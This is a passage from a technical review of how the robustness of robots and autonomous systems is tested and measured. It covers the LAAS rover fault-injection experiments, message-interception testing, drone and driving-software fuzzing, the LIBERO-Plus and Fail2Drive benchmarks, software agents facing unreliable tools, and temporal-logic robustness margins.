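- Preparation: an activity may start only after certain other activities have finished successfully.
- Exclusion: two particular activities may not run at the same time, and the newer request wins.

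They then wrote a "golden script", a normal mission in which the rover drives to set coordinates, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. They mutated it into 300 scripts by deleting a request, inserting an extra one or swapping the order of two. The executive layer rejected seven of these as obviously faulty. They ran the other 293 on each of three versions of the functional layer, using a simulated robot so that incorrect behaviour could not cause damage. A full set took about 25 hours, or five minutes a script.

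In FARM terms, the golden script was the activity, the mutations were the faults, and the logs of every request and reply were the readouts. The researchers did not check whether the rover achieved its goals, because a mission with randomly shuffled commands may no longer have sensible goals.

The first version, GenoM, was a well-established LAAS implementation with built-in protection for only the initialisation and interruption families. The second, BIP-A, was an early implementation based on BIP, a framework for building software from formal models. It was supposed to protect all four families. For a later version, BIP-B, the developers corrected several faults, including some that the tests on BIP-A had exposed.

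### Judging a single request

Take the property that the rover's navigation module must initialise before it drives anywhere. Let *x* be a request to drive and *q* a request to initialise. The oracle first works out whether the precondition was true when the request arrived:

*C*(*x*) is true if some *q* received the reply "ok" before the time of *x*.

The functional layer respects the property if *C*(*x*) is true or if the layer rejects *x*. A layer that rejected every request would therefore respect the property, but the rover would never move. For this reason, the oracle checks what happened to the request and, if the layer rejected it, the reason given in the reply.

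| | The layer executes *x* | It rejects *x* because of this property | It rejects *x* for another reason | The log ends before a final reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C*(*x*) is true | True negative | False positive | Other positive | No conclusion |
| *C*(*x*) is false | False negative | True positive | Other positive | No conclusion |

"Positive" means the protection acted, and "true" means it was right to act or not to act. A false negative is the dangerous mistake because the rover sets off with a navigation module that isn't ready, while a false positive only wastes a good command. An "other positive" counts neither for nor against the property.

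The oracle needs only the log, so testers can use it on software whose internal workings they cannot see. If they think of another safety property, they can check the old logs against it in about 30 minutes instead of running the scripts for another 25 hours.

### Two measures and two rankings

Powell and colleagues summarised the results as trace robustness and the true positive rate. Trace robustness is the share of the 293 scripts that ran without hanging or producing any false negatives or false positives. The true positive rate is the share of requests needing protection for which the protection acted correctly.

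| | GenoM | BIP-A | BIP-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts that hung | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| Scripts with a false negative | 74 | 40 | 11 |
| Scripts with a false positive | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad scripts in total | 76 | 80 | 12 |
| Trace robustness | 74.1% | 72.7% | 95.9% |
| True positive rate, all properties | 93.1% | 96.3% | 99.7% |

BIP-B is the best version on both measures. GenoM is slightly ahead of BIP-A on trace robustness but behind it on the true positive rate. Their order differs mainly because BIP-A hung 42 times. A hang makes the whole script count as a failure, which lowers trace robustness, but a request that never gets a final reply receives no verdict, so it doesn't lower the true positive rate. GenoM never hung, but it let through more requests that it should have stopped.

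GenoM leads on trace robustness by only four scripts out of 293, which should not count for much with a buyer. The true positive rates can also mislead. GenoM's overall rate was 93.1%, even though it scored zero on two of the four families, preparation and exclusion, for which it had no protection. It scored almost 100% on the other two, which must have come up much more often in the scripts. If each family counted equally, GenoM would score 49.9%, BIP-A 73.9% and BIP-B 99.7%.

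BIP-A also scored zero on the preparation family of properties, which surprised the researchers because it was supposed to enforce them. Somebody had accidentally left the relevant part out of the model, so the test was useful for debugging as well as comparison.

GenoM's false positives were cases where it appeared to interrupt an activity without reason. The researchers discovered that GenoM gives every initialisation request priority over every activity. This feature was undocumented, and they had based the oracle on the documentation. Changing the oracle to match GenoM's actual behaviour would have eliminated these false positives, but both BIP versions would have scored worse because their developers did not know about the feature and had not included it.

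### Eleven doubtful verdicts

BIP-B had only 12 bad scripts, so the researchers examined them all by hand. One had hung because of a defect in the program that translated the BIP model into code, which meant the software on the robot did not faithfully match the model its developers had formally proven. The other 11 contained false negatives, which the researchers attributed to errors in the oracle's judgments.

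The cause was a delay between events inside the functional layer and their appearance in the log. Suppose the navigation module finishes initialising at 100 milliseconds, and a request to drive reaches it at 101. The module is ready, so it correctly accepts the request. But the logger recorded the request at 99 milliseconds, on its way to the module, and records the "ok" reply from the initialisation at 102. The request therefore comes first in the log, so the oracle evaluates the precondition as false and records a false negative.

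Without these 11 scripts, BIP-B has one bad script, and its trace robustness rises from 95.9% to 292/293, or 99.7%. The explanation is plausible, since such reversals can happen only when two events are nearly simultaneous, and the researchers found a plausible sequence of events for each case. However, they looked harder for evidence that the software had behaved correctly than for evidence that it had failed. The same delay can make a real false negative look like correct behaviour, with no sign in the log that anything needs checking. Powell and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that extremely critical systems need closer observation than a log of requests and replies.

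The corrected 99.7% is also not comparable with the scores of the other two versions, which had too many false negatives to examine by hand. Some of those may also have been mistakes, but it would take a great many to change the ranking. If the oracle had wrongly marked 11 of GenoM's scripts as failures too, GenoM would still score only 77.8%.

### Altering messages on a running robot

The Dala tests changed which requests the rover received and in what order, but not the values inside them. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, criticised this choice of faults as too simple. Their system, ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), adapts Ballista's lists of awkward values to robots. Over five years they used it on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles for land, sea and air, and analysed more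 than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects.

Ballista's method does not transfer directly to robots. Unlike a file-reading function, a robot's software keeps a record of where the robot has been, depends on the order and timing of events, and consists of many modules that send each other messages. The robot's actions also change the sensor readings it receives next. Suppose a tester feeds the rover recorded sensor readings with one bad value inserted, and the rover swerves. The recording still shows it driving straight ahead, so the rest of the test is meaningless.

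Hutchison and colleagues solved this by intercepting messages between the modules of a running robot or simulation. Their tool, ASTAA, passes most messages through unchanged and alters only what the test specifies. For example, it can set the speed in every wheel-sensor message to infinity between seconds 12 and 14. The other readings remain genuine, so the loop stays intact.

The researchers also replaced Ballista's oracle, which detects only crashes and hangs. ASTAA also checks for violations of safety invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as "the robot does not move while the emergency stop is on". Robots need this check because a vehicle that stops when its software crashes may be safer than one that keeps running and exceeds its speed limit. About 69% of the bugs showed up as crashes or hangs, but for some systems the testers had no safety specification and could check for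 little else. For one system that had a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or hang, so Ballista's oracle would have missed them.

Several of the bugs were simple programming mistakes with physical consequences. One robot compared its speed with a limit and slowed down if the speed was higher. When ASTAA replaced the speed with NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero), the robot accelerated indefinitely. Checking whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns false, so the software never slowed the robot down. Another vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because its software compared the limit with a negative speed.

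The reversing bug shows why the genuine messages matter, because no bad value would have exposed it while the vehicle was going forwards. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify by whether they needed genuine messages to appear, 74 did. Those messages either put the robot into the state needed to trigger the bug or kept it running long enough for the effect to appear.

A single bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs, and another 22% needed several bad fields in one message. A tester might not have found these bugs by inventing messages from scratch, because many also required suitable ordinary values in other fields, often for a total of 10 to 14 fields. A live message already has suitable values in nearly all of them.

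Hutchison and colleagues judged that simple checks on incoming data would have prevented most of the bugs. Checking single values, for instance by rejecting NaN, would have prevented 58, and checking that values agreed with each other would have prevented 40. Only 14 would have got past both kinds of check. Developers do not always accept reports of such bugs. When the testers reported that one robot's arm could swing into its own base, the developers dismissed the input that caused it as implausible. They fixed the bug a few weeks later, after they had triggered it by accident and the arm had badly damaged an expensive gripper or tool at its end.

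These results are better evidence about bugs than about robustness. The researchers did not compare ASTAA with other methods, most of the systems were prototypes, and confidentiality prevented them from publishing results for any particular robot. They report how many bugs they found but not what share of tests failed, so readers cannot use the figures to compare how robust different robots are, as Powell and colleagues could compare their three versions.

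### Tracing a component's bug to an outside input

More than half of the bugs ASTAA found came from testing parts of a robot separately. Such tests are fast, but the developers with the damaged arm reasonably asked whether that input could ever occur. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues tried to answer this question automatically. Their method, RIOT, has four steps, which they demonstrated on the software of a Husky, a small commercial rover.

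They first tested one component, the module that plans and follows paths, by altering a recording of a few thousand messages until the module crashed. In the second step, generalisation, they looked for the general condition that caused the crash. Software removed messages from the recording until only one was left, a map update. Varying the fields of that message then showed that the module crashed whenever the product of two coordinates, *x* and *y*, was negative or very large.

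In the third step, permeability analysis, the researchers varied the robot's external inputs one after another and compared the internal values with those from undisturbed runs to find which inputs affected them. The coordinates responded to the robot's speed and its user-set destination, among other inputs. In the last step, activation, an optimisation program adjusted these inputs to move the coordinates towards values that satisfied the rule. The program succeeded, and sending the robot to a destination in a narrow strip at the bottom of the map, with *y* between −100 and −80, crashed the path module.

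These destinations were ordinary numbers, so they would not have been on a list of awkward values like Ballista's. Random testing would probably have been slow too. Katz and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the strip, which implies that roughly one random destination in 26,000 falls inside it.

The example is less convincing than it first appears, because the Husky's normal software ignores the map updates in question. The researchers had to modify the software before the bug could have any effect, and no outside input could trigger the crash in the original robot. RIOT did show how to connect an internal bug to an outside input, but only on the modified robot. Failing to find such a connection wouldn't prove that a component's bug is harmless, since the optimisation program may have missed the inputs that trigger it.

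### Newer tests of cars and drones

Interception is now a common way to test robots. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a module for a self-driving racing car that receives the messages between the car's programs, alters chosen parts and sends them on, while the other programs run as usual. *FaultGene* (2026) covers bad timing in driving software. Its testers delay the timestamps on sensor data and treat a camera frame or laser scan as lost when the delay exceeds what the perception software can tolerate.

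Fuzzing has also spread from Unix programs to robots, with oracles adapted to them. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, tools such as ROZZ and RoboFuzz can check for violations of physical constraints as well as memory errors and crashes. RVFuzzer changes a vehicle's control parameters and checks for unstable motion, a sign that the software accepted settings it should have rejected. In *FuzzSense* (2025), Roberts, Teply and colleagues altered the data from a simulated car's laser sensor and found vulnerabilities in Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

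All these tools need somebody to decide in advance what counts as wrong behaviour. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, used language models to do much of this when looking for flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source drone autopilots. One model analyses the parts of the code that a given command affects and proposes a flaw and the behaviour that would reveal it, so each suspected flaw has its own oracle. A second writes a test and runs it in a simulator, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour.

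The first model generated 428 potential flaws, but 235 of them depended on hardware that the simulator lacked, such as a camera mount. Of the 193 tested, the log reader flagged 147. Two human experts rejected 40 of these and removed duplicates, leaving 105 previously unknown flaws. More than half, 57, were failures to handle input properly. For example, PX4 accepted a circular fence with a negative radius, which can leave the drone with no permitted place to fly.

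Another 29 flaws arose because different parts of the autopilot had inconsistent information about the drone's current state. In one of these, a timing flaw, a PX4 drone told to pause during a mission sometimes switched its displayed mode to "Hold" but kept flying towards the next waypoint, because the navigation software was still using the old target. An operator who paused the drone to avoid an obstacle would see a display indicating that it had paused. An oracle that relies on replies, like the one for Dala, could easily have passed this run as correct. The log reader could detect the flaw because it also had the drone's position and speed.

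The log reader also makes mistakes. Liang and colleagues tested it on 50 flight logs, half of which contained a confirmed flaw. It detected 19 of the 25 flaws and raised three false alarms. When they did not specify which flaw to look for, it detected 18 but raised 11 false alarms. An older detector, trained on motion data such as speed and acceleration, detected only four and raised 15 false alarms.

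Even 19 out of 25 may overstate how well the log reader recognises real flaws. The 25 confirmed flaws came from the main experiment, where the experts had checked only what the log reader reported, so it had already recognised every one of them once. It still missed six the second time, so some of the 46 suspected flaws it dismissed in the main experiment may have been real.

The total of 105 is also a poor guide to how robust PX4 and ArduPilot are, because it depends on which commands the first model examined, what the simulator could test and how good the models were. An operator choosing between the two autopilots would learn more from running the same set of bad commands on both, as Powell and colleagues did with Dala. The newly discovered flaws would be a good source of commands for such a test.

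## How is robustness to a difficult environment measured?

To measure how well a rover copes with difficult terrain, testers keep its mission the same, make the terrain harder and compare the results with those from normal terrain. For example, they could send the rover to five rocks across open ground, and then to the same five rocks with ridges in the way. If they also moved the rocks farther away, they couldn't tell whether a lower score was due to the ridges or the longer drives.

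Testers also have to decide which runs count. *WZPlanner* (2026) tests simulated driving through roadworks by replaying the same 76 scenarios on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night. If a car crashes or gets stuck, the run counts with a reduced score. If the simulator itself breaks down, the testers repeat the run with the same settings. Dropping every unfinished run would make the cars that crash most in fog look better than they are.

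### Drops, ratios, worst cases and curves

Let *s*₀ be a system's success rate in normal conditions and *s*₁ its success rate in harder ones. Testers summarise the difference in several ways:

- The absolute drop is *s*₀ − *s*₁, in percentage points.
- The ratio is *s*₁/*s*₀, the share of its normal success that the system keeps.
- The worst case is the lowest success rate in any of the conditions tested.
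- A severity curve plots success against the strength of the disturbance, such as the height of the ridges.

The drop and the ratio can both favour a bad system, as these invented numbers show:

| | Open ground | Among ridges | Absolute drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rover | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 80% |
| Weak rover | 20% | 19% | 1 point | 95% |

The weak rover looks better on both measures, but the strong one completes almost four times as many missions among the ridges. The weak rover fails so often on open ground that its success rate can't drop much further among the ridges. Testers should publish both success rates alongside any ratio so that readers can see this. The ratio still helps engineers decide what to work on next. The strong rover probably needs work on ridges, while the weak one needs work on ordinary driving first.

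Averaging over several kinds of difficulty can also hide a severe failure in one of them. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a learned policy for a robot arm under several changes to its surroundings. The policy's success rate fell by 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, by 1.1 with a new background and by 0.5 with sensor noise. When the researchers moved the camera, it fell by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. The average drop is 20.5 points, which is far from all four results. The worst case is more useful to someone installing the arm, who would then know to bolt the camera down. But adding conditions to a test can only worsen the worst case or leave it unchanged, so two systems' worst cases are not comparable if they were tested under different conditions.

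A severity curve can show whether performance declines gradually or collapses. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed the commands of a simulated self-driving car, which kept steering and braking as before until each new command arrived. Its driving score, out of 100, was 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000. A single test at 100 milliseconds would have missed the collapse, and a single test at 1,000 would have suggested that the car could hardly drive at all. (In the Dagstuhl categories, this is robustness in real-time implementation.)

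The decline can also be sudden. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), one driving model's score on a single scene fell from 94.4 with a clear image to 86.4 at a blur radius of 5. At a radius of 6, the model planned a path off the drivable area. The researchers' rule for choosing this scene required the model to fail at radius 6, so the example shows that sudden failure can happen, but not how often.

### One planner against two

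In the LAAS experiment on redundant planners, Powell and colleagues varied the obstacles and the faults separately so they could distinguish robustness from fault tolerance. They compared two simulated rovers, Robot1 and RobotFT. Robot1 had one planner, which used Model1, a planning model that had already worked on a real robot indoors and outdoors. RobotFT had two planners, one using Model1 and the other using Model2, a new model deliberately designed to differ from Model1. For example, Model1 describes the rover's position by coordinates, while Model2 uses named places such as the starting point.

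A simple program called FTplan managed the two planners on RobotFT:

1. FTplan chooses a planner, avoiding the one whose plan has just failed if it can, and starts a timer.
2. If the timer runs out before a plan arrives, FTplan marks that planner as failed and asks the other one.
3. If a plan arrives, the rover carries it out, and a goal checker keeps track of which goals are still achievable.
4. If the plan fails along the way, FTplan asks the other planner for a new plan from the rover's current situation.
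5. The cycle continues until no achievable goals remain. If both planners fail in a row to find a plan from the same situation, FTplan tells the operator that the mission has failed, so that the rover can go into a safe state.

The full design also had a plan analyser, which would check each plan before the rover carried it out. The researchers did not build it, because designing one is a research topic in itself.

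FTplan may go back to a planner that failed earlier. Powell and colleagues explain that an obstacle can make a correct plan fail, and that a planner with a fault can still work well where the fault stays dormant. FTplan responds the same way whether an obstacle or a fault made the last plan fail, so the second planner might also help when neither planner has a fault. To find out, testers have to run both rovers without faults as well.

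The researchers used four worlds with increasingly difficult obstacles and four missions with increasingly demanding sets of photographs and communication windows. They ran each of the 16 combinations three times, which makes 48 runs for each fault scenario. A software tool then introduced 28 different faults into Model1, on both rovers. The design allows four comparisons:

| Comparison | What differs | What it shows |
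|---|---|---|
| Robot1 without faults, in easy and hard worlds | The obstacles | Robustness |
| Robot1 with and without faults, in the same worlds | The fault | How much harm the faults do |
| Robot1 and RobotFT with the same faults, in the same worlds | The second planner | Fault tolerance |
| Robot1 and RobotFT without faults, in the same worlds | The second planner | Whether redundancy helps or hurts when nothing is broken |

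"Robustness" here has the meaning Lussier and colleagues gave it, since the rovers had no advance information about the obstacles. A mission counted as failed if the rover missed even one goal, so this measure tests for correct service. Powell and colleagues call it pessimistic, and they also counted photographs, transmissions and returns to base separately. Those counts are closer to measuring acceptable service, because they give a rover credit for taking four photographs out of five.

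### What the second planner achieved

With faults present, RobotFT failed 41% fewer missions than Robot1 in the three easier worlds and 29% fewer across all four. The benefit looks smaller across all four because even a planner without faults often failed in the last world, which has many long, thin obstacles.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Robot1 failed 100 missions in the easier worlds and RobotFT failed 59, a reduction of 41%. If the obstacles in the hardest world caused each rover to fail another 41 missions, the totals would be 141 and 100, a reduction of only 29%, although the second planner would still have saved the same 41 missions. A tester could therefore make fault tolerance look better by leaving out the hardest world, or worse by adding more worlds like it.

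Failures that occur in the hardest world without any fault are evidence about robustness, but they are hard to interpret. A planner may fail because its search takes too long or because no plan would work. For example, no rover could pass the test if every route past the obstacles misses at least one communication window. Testers can rule out an impossible mission by showing that some system, perhaps one with a complete map, can finish it.

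RobotFT with faults also did worse than Robot1 without them, even though RobotFT always had one model free of injected faults. Powell and colleagues explain that RobotFT discovered a bad plan only when the plan failed during execution, which was sometimes too late. For example, if the faulty Model1 allows too little time for a drive, the rover arrives late and misses the orbiter. RobotFT can then use Model2 to plan the rest of the mission correctly, but the communication window has passed. The plan analyser, which RobotFT lacked, might have caught the mistake before the rover set off.

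Since all 28 faults were in Model1, the experiment provides little evidence about a robot whose models both contain serious faults, perhaps at the same point. Each combination was also run only three times, although identical runs could end differently because small changes in the order in which the computer ran its tasks sometimes made an action fail. A robot that completes a mission half the time has a one-in-eight chance of completing it in all three runs. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions about single combinations would need more runs, but each run took about 20 minutes. At that rate, testing 28 faults on one rover takes nearly 450 hours.

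### Robot arms under seven kinds of change

Benchmarks for learned policies have far more test cases, because the tasks are short and simulated. LIBERO is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered these tasks in seven ways and tested ten policies. The results for three of the policies show how much they differed (success rates in per cent):

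| | Normal | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

The other two changes were new backgrounds and sensor noise. The scores of OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA differ by less than two points in normal conditions but by 55 points once the camera moves, so normal scores alone would not reveal this gap.

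For policies trained only on normal scenes, changes in lighting or layout are adverse situations that come from the environment, so most of these tests fit the LAAS definition of robustness. Changing the starting pose fits less well, because the pose is part of the robot's own state. Comparing each policy with its own score under normal conditions is closer to the ISO/IEC definition.

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, though some arguably are not. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, and in other trials moved it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. They also sorted the altered tasks into five levels of difficulty based on how often four of the policies succeeded. The success rate of those four policies is therefore bound to fall from one level to the next, whatever the physical size of the change. Plotting success rate against degrees of camera movement would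 be more useful to an engineer, who can measure degrees on a real robot.

They also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once, using 2,000 trials for each condition. If two changes act independently, their ratios multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy succeeds in 90% of normal trials, 60% with a moved camera and 75% with sensor noise. It keeps two thirds of its success after the first change and five sixths after the second, so with both it should succeed in

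90% × 2/3 × 5/6 = 50%

of trials. The measure that Fei and colleagues used is zero when a policy exactly meets this prediction and negative when it does worse. They found consistently negative values, so someone who tests each change separately and multiplies the ratios will probably be too optimistic about a place that is both badly lit and full of clutter.

### Newer policies on the same tasks

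Some of these weaknesses have since shrunk. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy that succeeds in 96.2% of trials when the arm starts in a new pose, while none of the ten policies from 2025 exceeded 50.3%. The new policy succeeds in 98.2% of trials in normal conditions, but in only 60.9% when the camera is moved and 58.4% when the layout changes. Another policy scores 14.9 points higher with a moved camera, so the choice between them depends on what is likely to change where the robot works.

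A single overall score depends on how many altered tasks of each kind the benchmark contains, which the score itself does not show. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one policy succeeded in 96.75% of trials on LIBERO and 80.03% across all 10,030 altered tasks, a ratio of 83%. *DIVA* (2026) lists 1,599 of these tasks with a moved camera but only 1,076 with a new background. A warehouse with fixed cameras and changing backgrounds would need different weights. The policy attempted each altered task only once. That is enough for an average over thousands of tasks but, as *RoboSeed* points out, not for judging whether the policy would succeed at the same task again.

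The official rules sensibly allow training on normal scenes only. Fei and colleagues gave one version of OpenVLA-OFT further training on more than 20,000 examples from altered scenes, and its overall success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra training is useful if the camera might move, but, as with domain randomization, the higher score covers only the kinds of change that the designers anticipated.

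### Robustness through inattention

Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm, which surprised Fei and colleagues. They suspected that the policies made little use of language, so they ran OpenVLA-OFT with no instructions at all. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they changed the instruction so that policies had to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the soup. A small drop in success after rewording can therefore mean that a policy is ignoring its instructions.

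Several policies also coped well with changes in lighting, but for a better reason. When the researchers blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies did use the camera images. When they blacked out only the main camera and left the one on the robot's wrist, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. The wrist camera gives a steady close-up view that lighting affects less, which makes this another case of functional redundancy.

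A fault in the test itself can also make policies look robust. *RageVLA* (2026) cites a bug report that, in a related benchmark called LIBERO-PRO, one kind of change to the instructions never reaches the policy. If the report is right, every policy will seem unaffected by that change. Testers can guard against both problems by including some changes that should alter the robot's behaviour, such as a new target, and checking that they do.

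### Driving through simulated bad weather

Many tests of driving software use damaged images. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) traces this method to ImageNet-C, which tested image classifiers on common types of image damage, graded by severity. Later benchmarks applied the method to sensor failure, motion, lighting and weather on the road.

*GraphWorld* (2026) tested a driving planner on recorded scenes with simulated snow, rain and fog. The planner's average collision rate was 0.08% with clean images, 0.17% in snow and fog, and 0.16% in rain. An older planner, SparseDrive, had rates between 0.30% and 0.36% in the same weather. When failures are rare and serious, it makes more sense to compare failure rates than success rates. In snow, the new planner kept 99.9% of its normal success rate, but its collision rate roughly doubled.

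These were open-loop tests, in which the software plans a path through a recorded scene but the car never follows it. A planner can do well in these tests for the wrong reason, like the arm that ignored its instructions. According to *Hidden Hazards*, when testers score plans on a popular set of recordings by their distance from the car's actual path, the score depends mostly on information about the car's own motion. Fog doesn't affect that information, so a planner that barely uses its cameras could seem robust to fog.

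Developers can also adapt their software to the test conditions beforehand. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that a driving model's path errors in corrupted conditions fell by an average of 50%, but the model had first adapted to the corruptions using part of the test data. A car cannot adapt this way before its first snowstorm.

### Pairs of routes that differ in one thing

In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its own plans, so an early mistake affects what happens next. The test usually produces a driving score, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) defines as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7, so a car that does each once but finishes the route scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The success rate is the share of routes the car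 finishes without any infraction. Rules about slow driving also affect the driving score. One model scores 65.89 when slow driving reduces the score, and 73.86 under rules that report slow driving separately and allow more time.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. They tested seven learned models, and on average the success rate fell by 22.8% of its normal value. The table gives three of these models and a rule-based program for comparison:

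| | Driving score, normal | Driving score, changed | Change in score | Success rate, normal | Success rate, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 24.7 | 24.5 | −0.8% | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| TransFuser++ | 83.3 | 75.4 | −9.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 | 73.3 | −16.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | 95.6 | 94.0 | −1.7% | 97.0% | 95.3% |

TCP is a real example of the weak rover. It kept 99% of its driving score on the changed routes, the best ratio in the table, but TransFuser++ scored three times as high on them. TCP's success rate fell by a fifth, so it doesn't look especially robust on that measure either. PlanT 2.0 led the learned models on normal routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones, even though the simulator gave it exact information about nearby objects.

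The rule-based program also received exact information, and its designers had extended it to handle the new situations, so its result is not evidence that it can cope with surprises. The result does show that the changed routes are passable. A similar check of the hardest LAAS world would have helped to interpret the results there.

The worst failures occurred when the car had to do something unusual. In one test, a wall blocks the road, and in four of the test's five versions the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest learned models went from nearly perfect results to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, has a laser sensor that can detect a wall whatever the picture on it. This redundancy ought to make a robot robust, but TransFuser++ had not learned during training to rely on the laser in this situation, so it did not use the readings.

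Gerstenecker and colleagues use the word "robustness" for only one of their four groups of tests. In that group, the new object shouldn't matter, such as a traffic cone in another lane, and the correct response is to carry on as normal. By the LAAS definition, the tests with the animals and the wall would also be tests of robustness.

By November 2026, scores on this benchmark had risen. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) added a supervising system to existing models and raised one model's combined score on normal and changed routes from 74.8 to 87.4. With another model, the score reached 90.3. The developers had extended their system specifically to handle the benchmark's unusual conditions. They also tested it on routes they had held back, where the score rose from 79.5 to 91.8. This is good evidence that the system works in new places, but weaker evidence that it would work with new kinds of obstacle.

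Tests outside a simulator have far fewer runs. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared a driving model with a fine-tuned version, which had received further training. Each had three runs in normal conditions and three in each of four adverse conditions: wet ground, mud, sun and raindrops. Both completed every normal run, so those runs alone could not distinguish them. In adverse conditions, the fine-tuned version completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. This difference is too large to be luck. The fine-tuned version's long-term completion rate is less certain, because a car that completes only 78% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 12 in a row.

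### Software agents with unreliable tools

A software agent's environment consists largely of other programs, such as search engines and booking systems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks, using 15 language models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In the second, τ-bench, the agent helps simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

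They changed the conditions in three ways:

- Tool faults: each time the agent used a tool, there was a 20% chance of trouble, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Changed interfaces: the tools returned the same information in a different form. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.
- Reworded requests: a language model rewrote each request in five ways, imitating people who type casually and make mistakes.

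The score for each change is a ratio with an upper limit of 1:

*R* = min(accuracy with the change / normal accuracy, 1)

Most agents scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed interfaces on τ-bench, and nearly as well on GAIA. Rewording caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

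The three scores measure different things, although Rabanser and colleagues group them all under robustness. Coping with a failed tool is robustness as Avižienis and colleagues define it if the tool is outside the agent, but fault tolerance in the LAAS sense if the tool is one of the agent's resources. Coping with a renamed field, which is not a fault, is closer to what Laprie called resilience. People routinely reword requests, so handling rewording counts as robustness only under the widest LAAS reading, which includes normal situations.

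Because the score cannot exceed 1, chance variation can make an agent seem less robust than it is when there are few tasks. In an invented example, rewording has no real effect on an agent with a normal accuracy of 50%, but by luck it scores 45% in one test and 55% in another. The ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, but the limit reduces the second to 1, so the average is 0.95 instead of 1. With only 26 tasks in τ-bench, scores slightly below 1 may mean very little.

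The rewording also sometimes changed the task. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. If many rewritten questions were easier in this way, the scores would understate how much casual wording lowers agents' performance.

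The high scores for tool faults also owe something to the design of the test. According to the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first attempt, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The share of calls that end in an error is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

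or about 2%, not 20%. An agent that makes 20 calls would receive at least one error in about 35% of its tasks, and could usually get past it by making the same call again. A harder test would pass every failure straight to the agent and keep some tools out of service for the whole task, so that the agent had to find another way to finish.

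## Can robustness be computed as a margin or a distance?

A success rate counts a rover that clears a rock by a centimetre the same as one that clears it by 10 metres. Several research groups have tried to replace each run's pass-or-fail result with a quantity, such as how close the rover came to failing or how strong a gust it could withstand. Engineers can calculate some of these quantities from a single recorded run. Others require a mathematical model of the rover, but can cover untested conditions.

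### Scoring a requirement over time

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements about what happens over time, such as "always stay clear of obstacles" or "eventually reach the goal". A run normally either satisfies such a requirement or violates it, and this yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a satisfying run came to violating it. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives an example in which a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Two signals satisfy this requirement, but one does so only barely, and a little noise makes it fail.

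They therefore measure a run by its distance from the nearest run with the opposite verdict. The distance between two runs is the largest gap between them at any one moment. Searching all possible runs for the nearest one is rarely practical, so Fainekos and Pappas estimate the distance with a few rules:

- A basic condition, such as "more than 2 metres from an obstacle", gets the distance to its boundary. The number is positive if the condition holds and negative if it doesn't.
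- "Always" takes the minimum over the period.
- "Eventually" takes the maximum over the period.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

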